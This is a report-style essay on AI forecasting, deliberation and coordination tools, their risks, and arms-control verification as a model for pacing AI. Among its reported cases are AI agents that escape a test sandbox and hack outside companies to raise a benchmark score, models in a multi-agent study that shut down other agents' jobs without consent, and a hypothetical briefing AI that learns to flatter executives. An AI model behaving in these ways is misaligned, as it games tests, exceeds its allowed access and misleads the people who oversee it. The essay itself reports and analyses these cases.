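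Even perfectly accurate answers to conditional questions could mislead. Suppose 20% of planned models are dangerous and the rest never cause accidents. Based on their tests, companies delay 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing an accident, or 5% if the company delays it. Half of the delayed models are then dangerous, so 2.5% of delayed models cause accidents. Only about 6% of the models that aren't delayed are dangerous, so about 0.6% of those cause accidents. Accurate forecasts of both figures would make delay look about four times as risky, even though delaying a dangerous model halves its risk.

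To avoid this, a forecaster has to hold the other facts fixed, including how bad the test results were. An AI can work through far more combinations of facts than a person can, but checking its answers is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had chosen differently. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what follows. However, rival AI companies are presumably harder to predict than a computer game.

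Forecasts of AI progress have been particularly poor. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Forecasters have underestimated AI every year, perhaps because they start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works well for elections but badly for a technology that keeps doing things it has never done before. Some experts count these misses as a single error, because AI's abilities tend to rise together. Either way, a chief executive should be wary of an AI forecast that the next model will be only slightly more capable.

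### When groups deliberate with AI

Tools that help groups agree have a shorter record and more mixed results. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested on thousands of people in the United Kingdom and described in 2024. Participants wrote their views on a political question, and the system drafted a group statement, then revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups ended up less divided, although the system's revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

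*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) set a harder test, in which groups had to make a decision. Its 879 participants chatted by text in groups of three and divided real donations among nine charities. The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator. The AI did not significantly improve consensus in either experiment.

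The two results are compatible. A group can approve of a well-written statement without agreeing on where its money should go. The Habermas Machine was also compared with a human mediator, whereas the charity groups without AI just talked to each other. Three strangers may not need a facilitator to share out about $25, the average per group from a total of $7,200. An AI mediator might be more useful when many parties have complicated positions and reasons to hide them, as in the invented talks between three AI companies, but the evidence from small groups gives this prediction little support.

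The main benefit of these tools may be scale. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expects AI to let tens of thousands of people take part in a structured discussion instead of dozens. Weinberg also warns that democratic institutions can't yet govern such discussions properly, so a government that bought the software tomorrow would still have to decide who sets the questions and what happens to the answers.

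### Slow agencies and fast hurricane forecasters

US federal agencies are adopting AI quickly by one measure. They reported 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 by 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which combines the agencies' own lists of AI uses with job listings, official memos and interviews with technologists at eight agencies.

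Five large agencies accounted for over half of the reported AI uses, and all 13 large agencies together accounted for 76%. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies five. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

These figures call for some caution because the agencies report on themselves and count differently. Some listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and no agency has to report national security uses. The study is therefore weak evidence about the officials most likely to face a high-stakes decision on AI, who could be well ahead of or behind the rest of the government.

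One obstacle is a shortage of skilled people. Since 2016, less than 3% of the government's technical job listings have mentioned AI skills. Staff also work in a culture that punishes risk, and several who had turned a pilot into a working system said they succeeded because they had a supportive boss. Getting a tool adopted at one of these agencies may depend as much on finding a sponsor there as on improving the software.

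Budgets are harder to speed up. Agencies start planning them 18 months before the financial year begins. An agency that first tried a forecasting tool in December 2026 would have missed the start of planning for the year beginning in October 2027. Dedicated funding for the tool might not arrive until October 2028, 22 months after the trial. A special technology fund can help, but applying to it takes a lot of paperwork. Even a formal survey of users can require an approval that takes six to nine months. Brookings warns that a better system may come out before a pilot reaches full scale.

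The US National Hurricane Center, also a federal body, has used AI models since June 2025. One of them, from Google DeepMind, was among the best at predicting storms' paths in its first season.

The center had some advantages that most agencies lack. Its forecasters already compared several models before issuing a forecast, so they could add the new one to their existing routine, much as American cities found it easier to reword a letter they already sent. The forecasters also kept the final say, and they could check the accuracy of DeepMind's model themselves by comparing each five-day forecast with the storm's actual position.

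Fast scoring matters more than it might seem. Suppose one forecaster really is better than another, by 0.02 on the average squared-error penalty, while the difference between them on a single question typically varies by 0.2. It takes about 400 independent questions to be reasonably sure who is better. At ten questions a week, that takes 40 weeks. A company that scores five forecasts about AI strategy a year would need 80 years. (Forecasts of the same storm aren't independent, so the hurricane center needs more than 400 too, but it gets them quickly.)

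A company can assess forecasters faster by asking smaller questions that it can score soon, such as whether a rival will rent another data centre by March. But a forecaster could be excellent at those and still have poor judgement about whether an untested kind of AI model is safe. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, trust a storm model partly because of its record of predicting storms.

### Whether any of this has improved a decision

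No published study appears to show that AI forecasting or deliberation tools have improved a consequential decision. The tournaments measure accuracy, and Brookings counts uses, not benefits. Better hurricane track forecasts should help officials evacuate the right towns, but accuracy scores don't measure whether that happens. The charity experiment came closest to testing for better decisions, since its groups made real choices and researchers assigned the AI at random. It found no significant improvement in consensus, though a group's choice could improve without more consensus.

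Trading gives the best hint that the tools can produce results. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. But a bet depends almost entirely on the forecast, and a trader can act within seconds without persuading a board. This case also isn't a controlled comparison, and newspapers are less likely to cover people who lost money with AI.

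The missing evidence counts less against the tools than it might seem to, because it would be very hard to get. The hypothetical better safety test raised the chance of a good choice by 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, say from 60% to 63%, researchers would need about 4,100 decisions with the tool and 4,100 without it. There will never be that many high-stakes AI decisions. Researchers could study smaller decisions instead, for example by randomising which grant applications get an AI forecast before a panel sees them, then checking the results a few years later. Someone should do this soon, since it needs no new technology.

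Until then, there is reason to expect the effect to be smaller than the accuracy scores suggest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that using forecasts may be harder than making them accurate. Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten. He asked two AI forecasters how likely a treaty was between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. His own movement had been putting its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the forecasters were good at.

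He may well have been right, given how badly forecasters have done on AI. A low chance of success doesn't prove that the work is a mistake, because a treaty could be valuable enough to be worth pursuing anyway. But a chief executive who wants to train the next model could use the same arguments to dismiss a forecast that waiting would be wise. Even people who already like forecasting can find good reasons to ignore a forecast, and most ministers and chief executives have much less experience with forecasts.

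Political suspicion could make this worse. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust AI models not to be subtly biased. The reply accepted that a lack of trust may hold back some uses, and suggested that testing the models' "epistemic virtue" would help. The reader still worried that half the public would see even a perfectly fair AI tool as biased to the left, and the other half would see it as biased to the right. Such tests would probably persuade regulators more easily than voters.

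### Stronger AI and today's tools

Another objection applies even to tools that work and have users. If much stronger AI arrives soon, it could do everything today's forecasting software does, and do it better, so the effort spent on that software would be wasted.

For software, the objection is mostly right. Metaculus has estimated that the extra programming around a forecasting bot improves it about as much as nine months of progress in general models would. Astral Codex Ten put the bots' lead over general models at about six months in November 2026, and expected general models to match top humans by the end of the year. Software is also getting cheaper to copy. One person built the bot that won the September Metaculus Cup in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

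Whether a product is worth building can depend on how quickly the customer can adopt it. A lead of six to nine months is no use to an agency that waits 22 months for funding, but it could be very useful to an AI company that installs the software in a week and has a training decision in the spring.

Data may stay useful for longer. Mantic, a British startup, gives its AI access to paywalled datasets, which its next model will also be able to use. An AI company's private record of its past tests, its teams' predictions and the outcomes could be even more valuable, because no outside model has learned from it. Researchers could give a new model only what the company knew at the time and score its predictions within days, instead of waiting years for a fresh record. This works only if somebody wrote down the teams' predictions when they made them, which takes little effort but can't be done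 afterwards.

Trust in a product lasts less long than people might expect, because the record of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. Federal security rules typically require a new assessment after a major change. It is safer to trust a method of scoring models. The hurricane center can replace DeepMind's model as soon as a better one appears, because it will measure both against the same storms. An AI company could likewise test every new model on the same archive of old questions and share the scores with its staff.

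Habits of using these tools can also outlast any particular model. Suppose the company makes it a rule that before each big training run the safety team records an AI forecast, the chief executive reads it, and both look at the result six months later. The rule doesn't depend on which AI makes the forecast. The first few forecasts may be mediocre, but by the fourth run the chief executive would have some idea of when to believe them, and would find it awkward to skip the step just because the answer was unwelcome.

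All this takes time, and there may be little of it on the silent path. Four training runs could happen within a couple of years, or within a few months if AI takes over the research. Most of the forecasts would not have been scored by then. A builder who expects to have so little time should start with the AI companies, use whatever model is best today, and spend less on the software than on getting the first forecast used in a real decision.

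## Whether better tools could do harm

A tool that is ready in time and improves its users' decisions can still leave the world worse off. Software that runs safety experiments might also help build more dangerous models. A negotiation system that helps three AI companies agree to wait could also help them agree to hide their test results. The people who promote these tools have described many of these dangers, but their answers are better for some tools than for others.

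### Speeding up the danger

People who think AI is already advancing too fast may object that building more AI tools could speed it up further. A successful tool could attract investment, teach developers new techniques or do some AI research itself, leaving everyone with less time to prepare.

The appendices to "AI Tools for Existential Security" say that whether a tool could do harm depends on how close it is to the core of AI research. Automated negotiation is far from that core. It might speed up AI progress by adding to the excitement about AI and bringing in money, but it would also slow progress by occupying talented engineers who could otherwise be building stronger models. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* agrees, because companies are already spending billions of dollars on general AI.

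Other tools are much closer to core AI capabilities. If AI can do three months of a safety team's research in three weeks, it can probably also do a lot of the work of building the next model. 80,000 Hours similarly worries that an AI system that is excellent at forecasting might also be better at planning how to take power from humans. Even a benchmark can cause trouble, because a model trained to do well on one task may improve at others. Forethought therefore prefers benchmarks with little of this spillover.

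For tools like these, Forethought counts any general speed-up as a harm to weigh against the benefit of having the tool sooner. In the earlier example of a virus-design capability and its defence, bringing the defence forward by three months raised its chance of arriving first from 37% to 57%. If the project also brings the capability forward by one month, that chance is only 50%. If it brings the capability forward by three months, the chance is back to 37%, and there are three fewer months for every other preparation.

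Suppose there is a 4% risk of an attack if the danger arrives first. The project that delays all other preparation by a month then reduces the risk by 0.13 × 4%, or about half a percentage point. It is worth doing only if the delay raises the risk of similar disasters by less than that. Nobody knows how much the delay would raise it, so people who agree about everything else could reasonably disagree about the project.

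Nielsen (2025) makes a more fundamental criticism in *ASI existential risk*, the text of a talk on artificial superintelligence. Nielsen was not responding to the appendices, but argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. That conflicts with Forethought's decision to put automated alignment research among the most promising tools. In Nielsen's view, a deep understanding of reality is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern materials and medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. Developers can likewise reuse the techniques that make a model safe to build a less safe one more cheaply.

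Nielsen's evidence includes work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with making pandemic agents. This is good evidence that people can cheaply remove safeguards from open models, but weaker evidence that research on safeguards makes models more dangerous in the first place.

The criticism also does not apply to much of the enabling approach. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that society can protect itself in other ways, such as controlling biological equipment and screening orders for viral sequences. But superintelligence could advance too suddenly for institutions to adapt. If so, people should start building those defences now, and be much more careful about automating AI research than about installing air filters.

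### Who gets the tools first

In a forum discussion of Forethought's work on which AI changes will come first, a reader pointed out that governments would probably get powerful epistemic tools before the public does. A government with authoritarian tendencies could use its better strategic insight to make its power permanent without having to mislead anyone, and people outside might never learn that the tools existed. Lizka Vaintrob agreed that it matters who can use the tools and who does, as well as what people build.

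"Charter tech", one of the tools in Forethought's series, could do harm if only one side has it. The software reads a constitution or a company's rules, works out who would gain power under them, and looks for ways to abuse them. If only a president's staff have it, they might find a loophole that lets them postpone an election. If the courts, the opposition and the newspapers have it too, somebody may find the loophole first and persuade the legislature to close it. Even a year could be too long for everyone else to wait for the software, because the president might have replaced the judges by then.

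80,000 Hours guesses that malicious people are not that common. On this view, most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation or fail to find a deal that would be better for everyone, and better tools would help with both. But Nielsen argues that many people have a strong desire to dominate others. People can also cause harm without malice, as colonial powers often did when they destroyed indigenous populations out of indifference.

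Even if 80,000 Hours is right about most people, the people who compete hardest for power may not be typical, and a single government would be enough to set up a permanent dictatorship. So it is not enough to argue that the tools will help more often than they harm, because the rare harms could be much larger.

The usual remedy is wide access. That won't happen automatically, because negotiation and arbitration could need a lot of computing power, which would benefit wealthy users most. Forethought suggests starting early, building openly, and focusing on users who might otherwise be slow to adopt the tools, such as diplomats and very large groups.

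Wide access helps most when defenders can see what they are defending against. Another reply in the forum discussion noted that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than coming up with a good one. But a government can keep its plans secret, so defenders may not know what to check for. A government might also be able to afford a million simulations for every hundred that a newspaper runs, so giving both the same software wouldn't make them equally capable.

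### Deals at everyone else's expense

In coordination tools, the privacy that lets honest rivals negotiate also protects conspirators. Forethought's examples include price-fixing, crime rings and coups.

Suppose a coup needs five of a country's nine generals. A general who wants to start one has to approach at least four others, and if each has a 30% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody does is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Now suppose each general could privately tell a confidential mediator, "I will join if four others do." The mediator would reveal nothing until there were five volunteers. A loyal general could still pretend to volunteer, but recruitment, the most dangerous part of organising a coup, would be much safer.

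Forethought also worries about tools that help people make binding commitments, because such tools can make threats believable. Suppose one government demands $3 billion from its neighbour and threatens a cyberattack that would cost the neighbour $10 billion and the attacker $5 billion. The neighbour can refuse, since the attacker would only lose money by going ahead. But if software will launch the attack automatically unless the money arrives, the neighbour loses less by paying.

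The neighbour's best protection is to be the first to start its own software, which makes paying impossible. This gives both governments a reason to rush, and if their systems start at the same time, the attack happens even though neither wanted it.

People can also commit too early. Governments could agree on how to divide the resources of space, or on whether AI systems have rights, and have AI enforce the agreement before anyone understands either issue well.

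Forethought's April 2026 piece on these tools responds by recommending "defense-favoured" versions, which help people protect themselves more than they help people do harm, rather than speeding up coordination technology in general. The safer choices include transparent facilitation of group discussions and charter tech that everyone can use. For tools that introduce people with shared interests, Forethought suggests filters that control who sees which information, to prevent surveillance without giving criminals a completely private way to find one another. Its sketch of automated arbitration includes regular audits and a right to appeal to humans, which would help people correct bad rulings.

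The piece also gives two reasons to work on coordination tools despite the dangers. First, the tools might be nearly necessary for getting through the AI transition safely, because companies that can't coordinate have an incentive to race. Second, somebody will almost certainly build them anyway, perhaps with less thought about who could misuse them.

The second reason supports changing the tools' design more than building them sooner. Even if conspirators will eventually get a confidential mediator, delaying that still helps. Forethought admits that it isn't yet confident which designs are best and has seen no convincing analysis elsewhere, so "defense-favoured" is more an aim than a tested category.

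Someone in the forum discussion also suggested that outsiders have a strong incentive to block a deal that harms them, which is true of the group but often not of its members. If three companies each gain $300 million from a secret deal that costs 100 million customers $12 each, the customers lose $1.2 billion in total, but hardly any of them would spend an afternoon fighting over $12. An AI delegate could fight the deal for them at almost no cost if it found out about the deal and could work with millions of other delegates.

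### A separate agent for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well AI agents coordinate when each works for a different person. They created 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In one arrangement, a single agent served everybody. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could send messages or leave comments for one another. In a third, each person had a separate agent, but the agents had no direct way to communicate.

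In the first setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight budget for using an AI model, but the budget was too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a software release, but there wasn't time to merge them all. The third was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment. The table shows the results for two of Anthropic's models. For the first two settings, it gives the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it gives how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

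| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The fourth setting was a shared food order or booking in which one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team of separate agents.

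The agents seldom failed because the tasks were too difficult. In the research budget setting, many did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic setting, facts about a patient sometimes arrived over several calls. In 80% of such cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get the appointment.

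More communication didn't always help, either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% in matched runs with them, perhaps because they could already read shared patient notes. In the food and booking setting, someone sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs. But only 47–67% of completed runs had the message in that agent's working context before it placed the order.

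In the research budget setting, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so a group can score well even when some of its members are treated badly. An AI judge decided what counted as consent, and the researchers didn't check its decisions against human ones.

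These results complicate the case for wide access. Giving everyone their own agent spreads power more evenly but can produce worse outcomes for the group. A single shared agent does better, but it has to see everyone's requests, which three rival AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

Some repairs didn't require switching to a single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. For food orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs in which Opus 5 teams had failed, adding a rule that an agent must read its messages before placing an order. With the rule, 73% of these runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were repeated unchanged.

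But someone had to be able to impose these rules on every agent. A clinic could do that for its own booking system, but companies whose agents meet in a negotiation would have to agree on the rules first. The experiment shows that a message channel and reasonable requests aren't enough. It had no neutral mediator of the kind Forethought proposes, so it doesn't test that design.

### Tools that weaken judgement

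Epistemic tools can mislead people even when nobody intends it. Forethought's *AI impacts on epistemics* points out that it is often hard to say what good reasoning looks like, so it is hard to tell a good tool from a bad one. An early tool with serious flaws might keep its users because they have learned to trust it. A company could also use profit as one of a model's training signals without noticing that this biases the model's answers.

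For the chief executive facing the training decision, flattery may be the greater danger. Suppose the AI system has learned from company executives' ratings of thousands of AI briefings. If they gave higher marks to briefings that agreed with them, the system may have learned to make going ahead sound reasonable. The chief executive would then be more confident in the decision without having better reasons for it.

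A more accurate tool can let more errors through if it makes people worse at checking. Suppose a briefing system gets 10% of its claims wrong and staff catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of its claims are wrong and go unnoticed. A new version gets only 5% wrong, but staff trust it so much that they catch just 10% of the errors. Now 4.5% of its claims are wrong and go unnoticed.

A small experiment gives some support to the idea that people think less when AI helps them. Fan, Tang, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, gave 117 university students a writing task with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing-analysis tools, or with no help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most but did not learn significantly more about the subject. They also tended to skip planning and to check their work less consistently. The experiment was too short to show a lasting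 loss of judgement, and a student revising an essay has less reason to be careful than a minister deciding whether to block a model.

Forethought's larger concern is that these effects could reinforce themselves. People who reason badly are worse at choosing tools that would help them reason better, and future models may learn from errors in text written by today's models. In the past, people and institutions adapted, and it took a lot of human work to keep deceiving them. AI could do that work cheaply and change things faster than people can adapt. Improvements can also reinforce themselves, since people with better tools are better at spotting bad ones. Forethought thinks either outcome is possible, which is a reason to be especially careful about the first tools that many people use.

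Simple habits could prevent some of the harm. Members of the safety team could write down their own forecasts before seeing the AI's, so that they stay in practice and notice when the two disagree. They could also put deliberate errors in a few briefings and measure how many their colleagues catch. In the example above, this test would have revealed the fall from 60% to 10% long before a serious decision depended on it.

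### Making the wrong person more competent

Most of the same objections apply to the direct approach. An adviser who helps a chief executive plan and negotiate better and foresee rivals' moves makes the executive more effective, which helps the world only if the executive is trying to do something good.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is an extreme example. Nielsen notes that it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific skill, and that its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to the historian Charles Townshend, the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, largely because it carried them out badly, and better advice would have made it much more deadly.

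Nobody taking the direct approach would knowingly advise such a group, but even a small chance of misjudging someone can matter. Suppose helping a well-meaning leader saves 100 lives on average, while helping a ruthless one causes 1,000 deaths. If there is a 10% chance that the leader is ruthless, the expected result is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, a net loss of 10 lives. The adviser would need to be at least 91% sure that the leader is well-meaning to do more good than harm on average.

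One advantage of the direct approach is that an adviser can judge a leader and refuse to help, whereas someone who publishes a forecasting tool can't choose who downloads it. But leaders change their minds and lose their jobs, and a forecasting team set up for a careful minister will still be there for the minister's successor.

An adviser's own judgement can also be wrong. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who in 1945 dismissed the atomic bomb as "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and assured President Truman that it would never work. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, and spoke as an expert in explosives. His mistake did little damage because a test proved him wrong within months. An adviser who is equally sure that a new AI model is harmless might be proved wrong only after the company has trained it.

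### Undoing a mistake

Direct advice can be harder to reverse than it looks. An adviser can quickly withdraw a bad recommendation, but it may already have led to a decision that is hard to undo. A mistaken recommendation to train a model, for example, matters little at first but a great deal once rivals have sped up in response.

Tools vary much more in how easily they can be reversed. A bad air filter is easy to replace. A company that runs a forecasting service on its own computers can correct it or shut it down, but it can't recall code that thousands of people have copied. Laws take longer to repeal than software takes to update. A tool built to make commitments permanent is the hardest to reverse, because its users wanted permanence.

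The two approaches also require trusting different numbers of people. The direct approach may depend on only an adviser, the chief executive and the head of the safety team, but it can fail if any one of them is dishonest or wrong. If each is 80% likely to be both honest and right, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three are is 0.8³, or about 51%.

A confidential mediator involves many more people, including its programmers, its operators and every company that uses it. But good design can make most of them less important. If five groups inspect the code, and each has an 80% chance of finding and reporting a hidden flaw, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. This also assumes that the groups' chances of missing the flaw are independent. If all five used the same AI model to inspect the code, the chance that they all miss it would be much higher.

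Letting anyone download a tool effectively means trusting everyone with it. This may be acceptable for a fact-checking tool, since even its worst user can do little harm with it, but not for software that could help someone design a virus. If a dangerous tool runs only on one company's computers, the company can cut off people who misuse it. But people then have to trust the company not to cut off a newspaper or an opposition party, which it could do just as easily.

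## Decisions that depend on tools: arms control and the pace of AI

Advisers and toolmakers often need each other. A chief executive might be willing to wait if two rivals also waited, but can't make that deal without a way to check on them. Even the best checking device is useless if nobody wants a deal. Nuclear arms control provides decades of evidence on how such tools and decisions combine. Most proposals that companies and politicians made in 2026 for slowing AI also depend on both.

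### An option and a choice

Let *p* be the chance that an option, such as a checkable agreement to wait, exists in time. Let *c* be the chance that the people in charge choose it if it exists. Then:

chance of the outcome = p × c

If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the chance of the outcome is 0.10. Raising *p* by 0.1 gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while raising *c* by 0.1 gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The same improvement adds more when made to the smaller factor, because it is multiplied by the larger one. Making both improvements gives 0.18, a gain of 0.08. This is slightly more than the separate gains of 0.02 and 0.05, which total 0.07, so each kind of work makes the other more valuable.

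Differences in cost can reverse the ranking. If raising *c* by 0.1 costs three times as much as raising *p* by 0.1, the builders gain 0.02 per unit of money and the advisers about 0.017.

The model fails when one factor affects the other. Leaders may be more willing to choose an option once they have seen it work. If raising *p* by 0.1 also raises *c* by 0.05, the result is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, the same as if the effort had gone into persuasion. A higher *c* can also raise *p*, as when a president who already wants a treaty pays engineers to make it checkable. But a half-finished tool can lower *c* by giving leaders an excuse to put off the decision.

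A treaty also needs at least two governments to agree to it. If two governments decide independently and each has a 45% chance of agreeing, *c* is only about 0.2.

### Counting missiles from orbit

In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union had no acceptable way to check each other's nuclear forces. President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each country let the other photograph it from the air, but Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. In August 1960, the United States recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. The mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. In a since-declassified report of September 1961, American intelligence sharply lowered its estimate of Soviet launchers able to hit the United States, to between 10 and 25.

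Satellites could observe a country without its permission, which got around the Soviet objection to inspectors. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Under Article I, neither country would start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. A protocol capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Under Article V, each side would check the other's compliance using "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them.

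These limits covered things that satellites could photograph. A missile silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig, and submarines came out of a few known shipyards, so regular satellite passes would probably reveal any serious cheating. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. An American Minuteman III missile could carry three and still counted as one launcher. Both countries kept adding warheads for years while staying within the limits.

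The agreement required more than the tools, and it came almost twelve years after the first Corona film. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze in 1964, when the Soviet Union was far behind and had little reason to accept. By the end of the decade it had nearly caught up. Johnson planned to open talks in 1968 but abandoned the plan when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. For most of the 1960s the scarce factor was *c*, so a better camera would have done little to bring a treaty closer.

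Politics could also undo a deal after leaders had made it. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved it. Verification played some part too, because the United States had just lost listening posts in Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests, and the treaty's critics emphasized the loss.

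Another treaty from 1972, the Biological Weapons Convention, suggests what happens without the tools. It banned germ weapons but had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded an enormous weapons programme after signing it. Later talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. The comparison between the two treaties is imperfect, since a germ laboratory is much easier to hide than a missile silo. But AI, like biological research, involves commercial secrets and equipment with many harmless uses.

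### Cutting up bombers

Satellites could confirm that a country had not built something, but proving that it had destroyed something took more cooperation, because a bomber that disappears from a runway may just be in a hangar.

The START treaty, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1991, included detailed instructions for destroying heavy bombers. Crews had to cut off the tail and both wings and then cut the rest of the fuselage in two. They had to cut through the fuselage at places that were obviously not assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the aircraft back together. At an air force base in Arizona, a crane dropped a steel blade weighing nearly six tonnes onto more than 350 B-52s. The crews left the pieces in the desert for about three months so that the other side's satellites could photograph them.

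None of this required new technology, and neither did on-site inspection, which the two countries had accepted in a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Inspectors could have visited missile bases decades earlier, but Soviet leaders refused for forty years until Gorbachev let them in. In the model's terms, a rise in *c* made a new option available, which is one of the cases where multiplying two separate numbers is misleading.

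Detection didn't guarantee compliance either. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in a place where another 1972 treaty prohibited it. Soviet officials denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and later took the radar down. The satellites had found the radar years before the Soviet government was willing to remove it.

### Checking an AI agreement

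Agreements to slow AI would need something similar. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the problem that rivals might want to slow down but can't be sure the others will. It points out that nuclear treaties rely on monitoring one essential ingredient, uranium. For AI, the closest equivalent is the specialised chip. Few companies can make the best ones, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

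Verifying a limit on AI development involves finding the chips, determining whether they are being used for a large training run, and confirming that a company's reported test results come from the model it actually uses. Finding large groups of chips is a bit like counting missile silos. Determining what the chips are doing is closer to counting warheads, because a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

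The size of a training run makes this harder. Laws such as the one in Illinois apply above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If an H100 chip does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 32,000 chips for three months. That is less than 3% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Yet according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. An agreement that limited only runs above that size would not cover most of those models, much as the 1972 agreement did not cover warheads.

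Even so, researchers are fairly optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that governments could verify many international AI agreements without speculative new technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment in monitoring equipment. The report estimates that a serious effort could make it possible within a few years to check compliance with rules on AI development in data centres.

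That last condition matters because nobody had installed such a system in American and Chinese data centres by the end of 2026, and "a few years" is a long time for people who expect AI to automate its own research in 2027 or 2028. Engineers also have to persuade both sides that the monitoring won't reveal secrets. Even so, the report makes a strong case that the main obstacles are time, money and consent rather than an unsolved scientific problem.

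### A request for the tools

The push to slow AI gathered speed after OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. The agents had hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook Sam Altman, who said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

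A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

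The letter therefore asked for a higher *p* and left *c* for later. It presupposed an international system for checking on AI development. None existed, so it asked the government to help build one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives the best argument for doing this early. Without the groundwork, governments may be unable to coordinate when they want to, or may have to use much worse methods.

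Asking for tools was also the easy part, because it required nothing of the companies. OpenAI backed the letter and said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A company could sincerely support this while training its next model at full speed. The letter would have put more pressure on the companies if it had named a test result or an incident that should trigger a slowdown.

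### Amodei's waiting period

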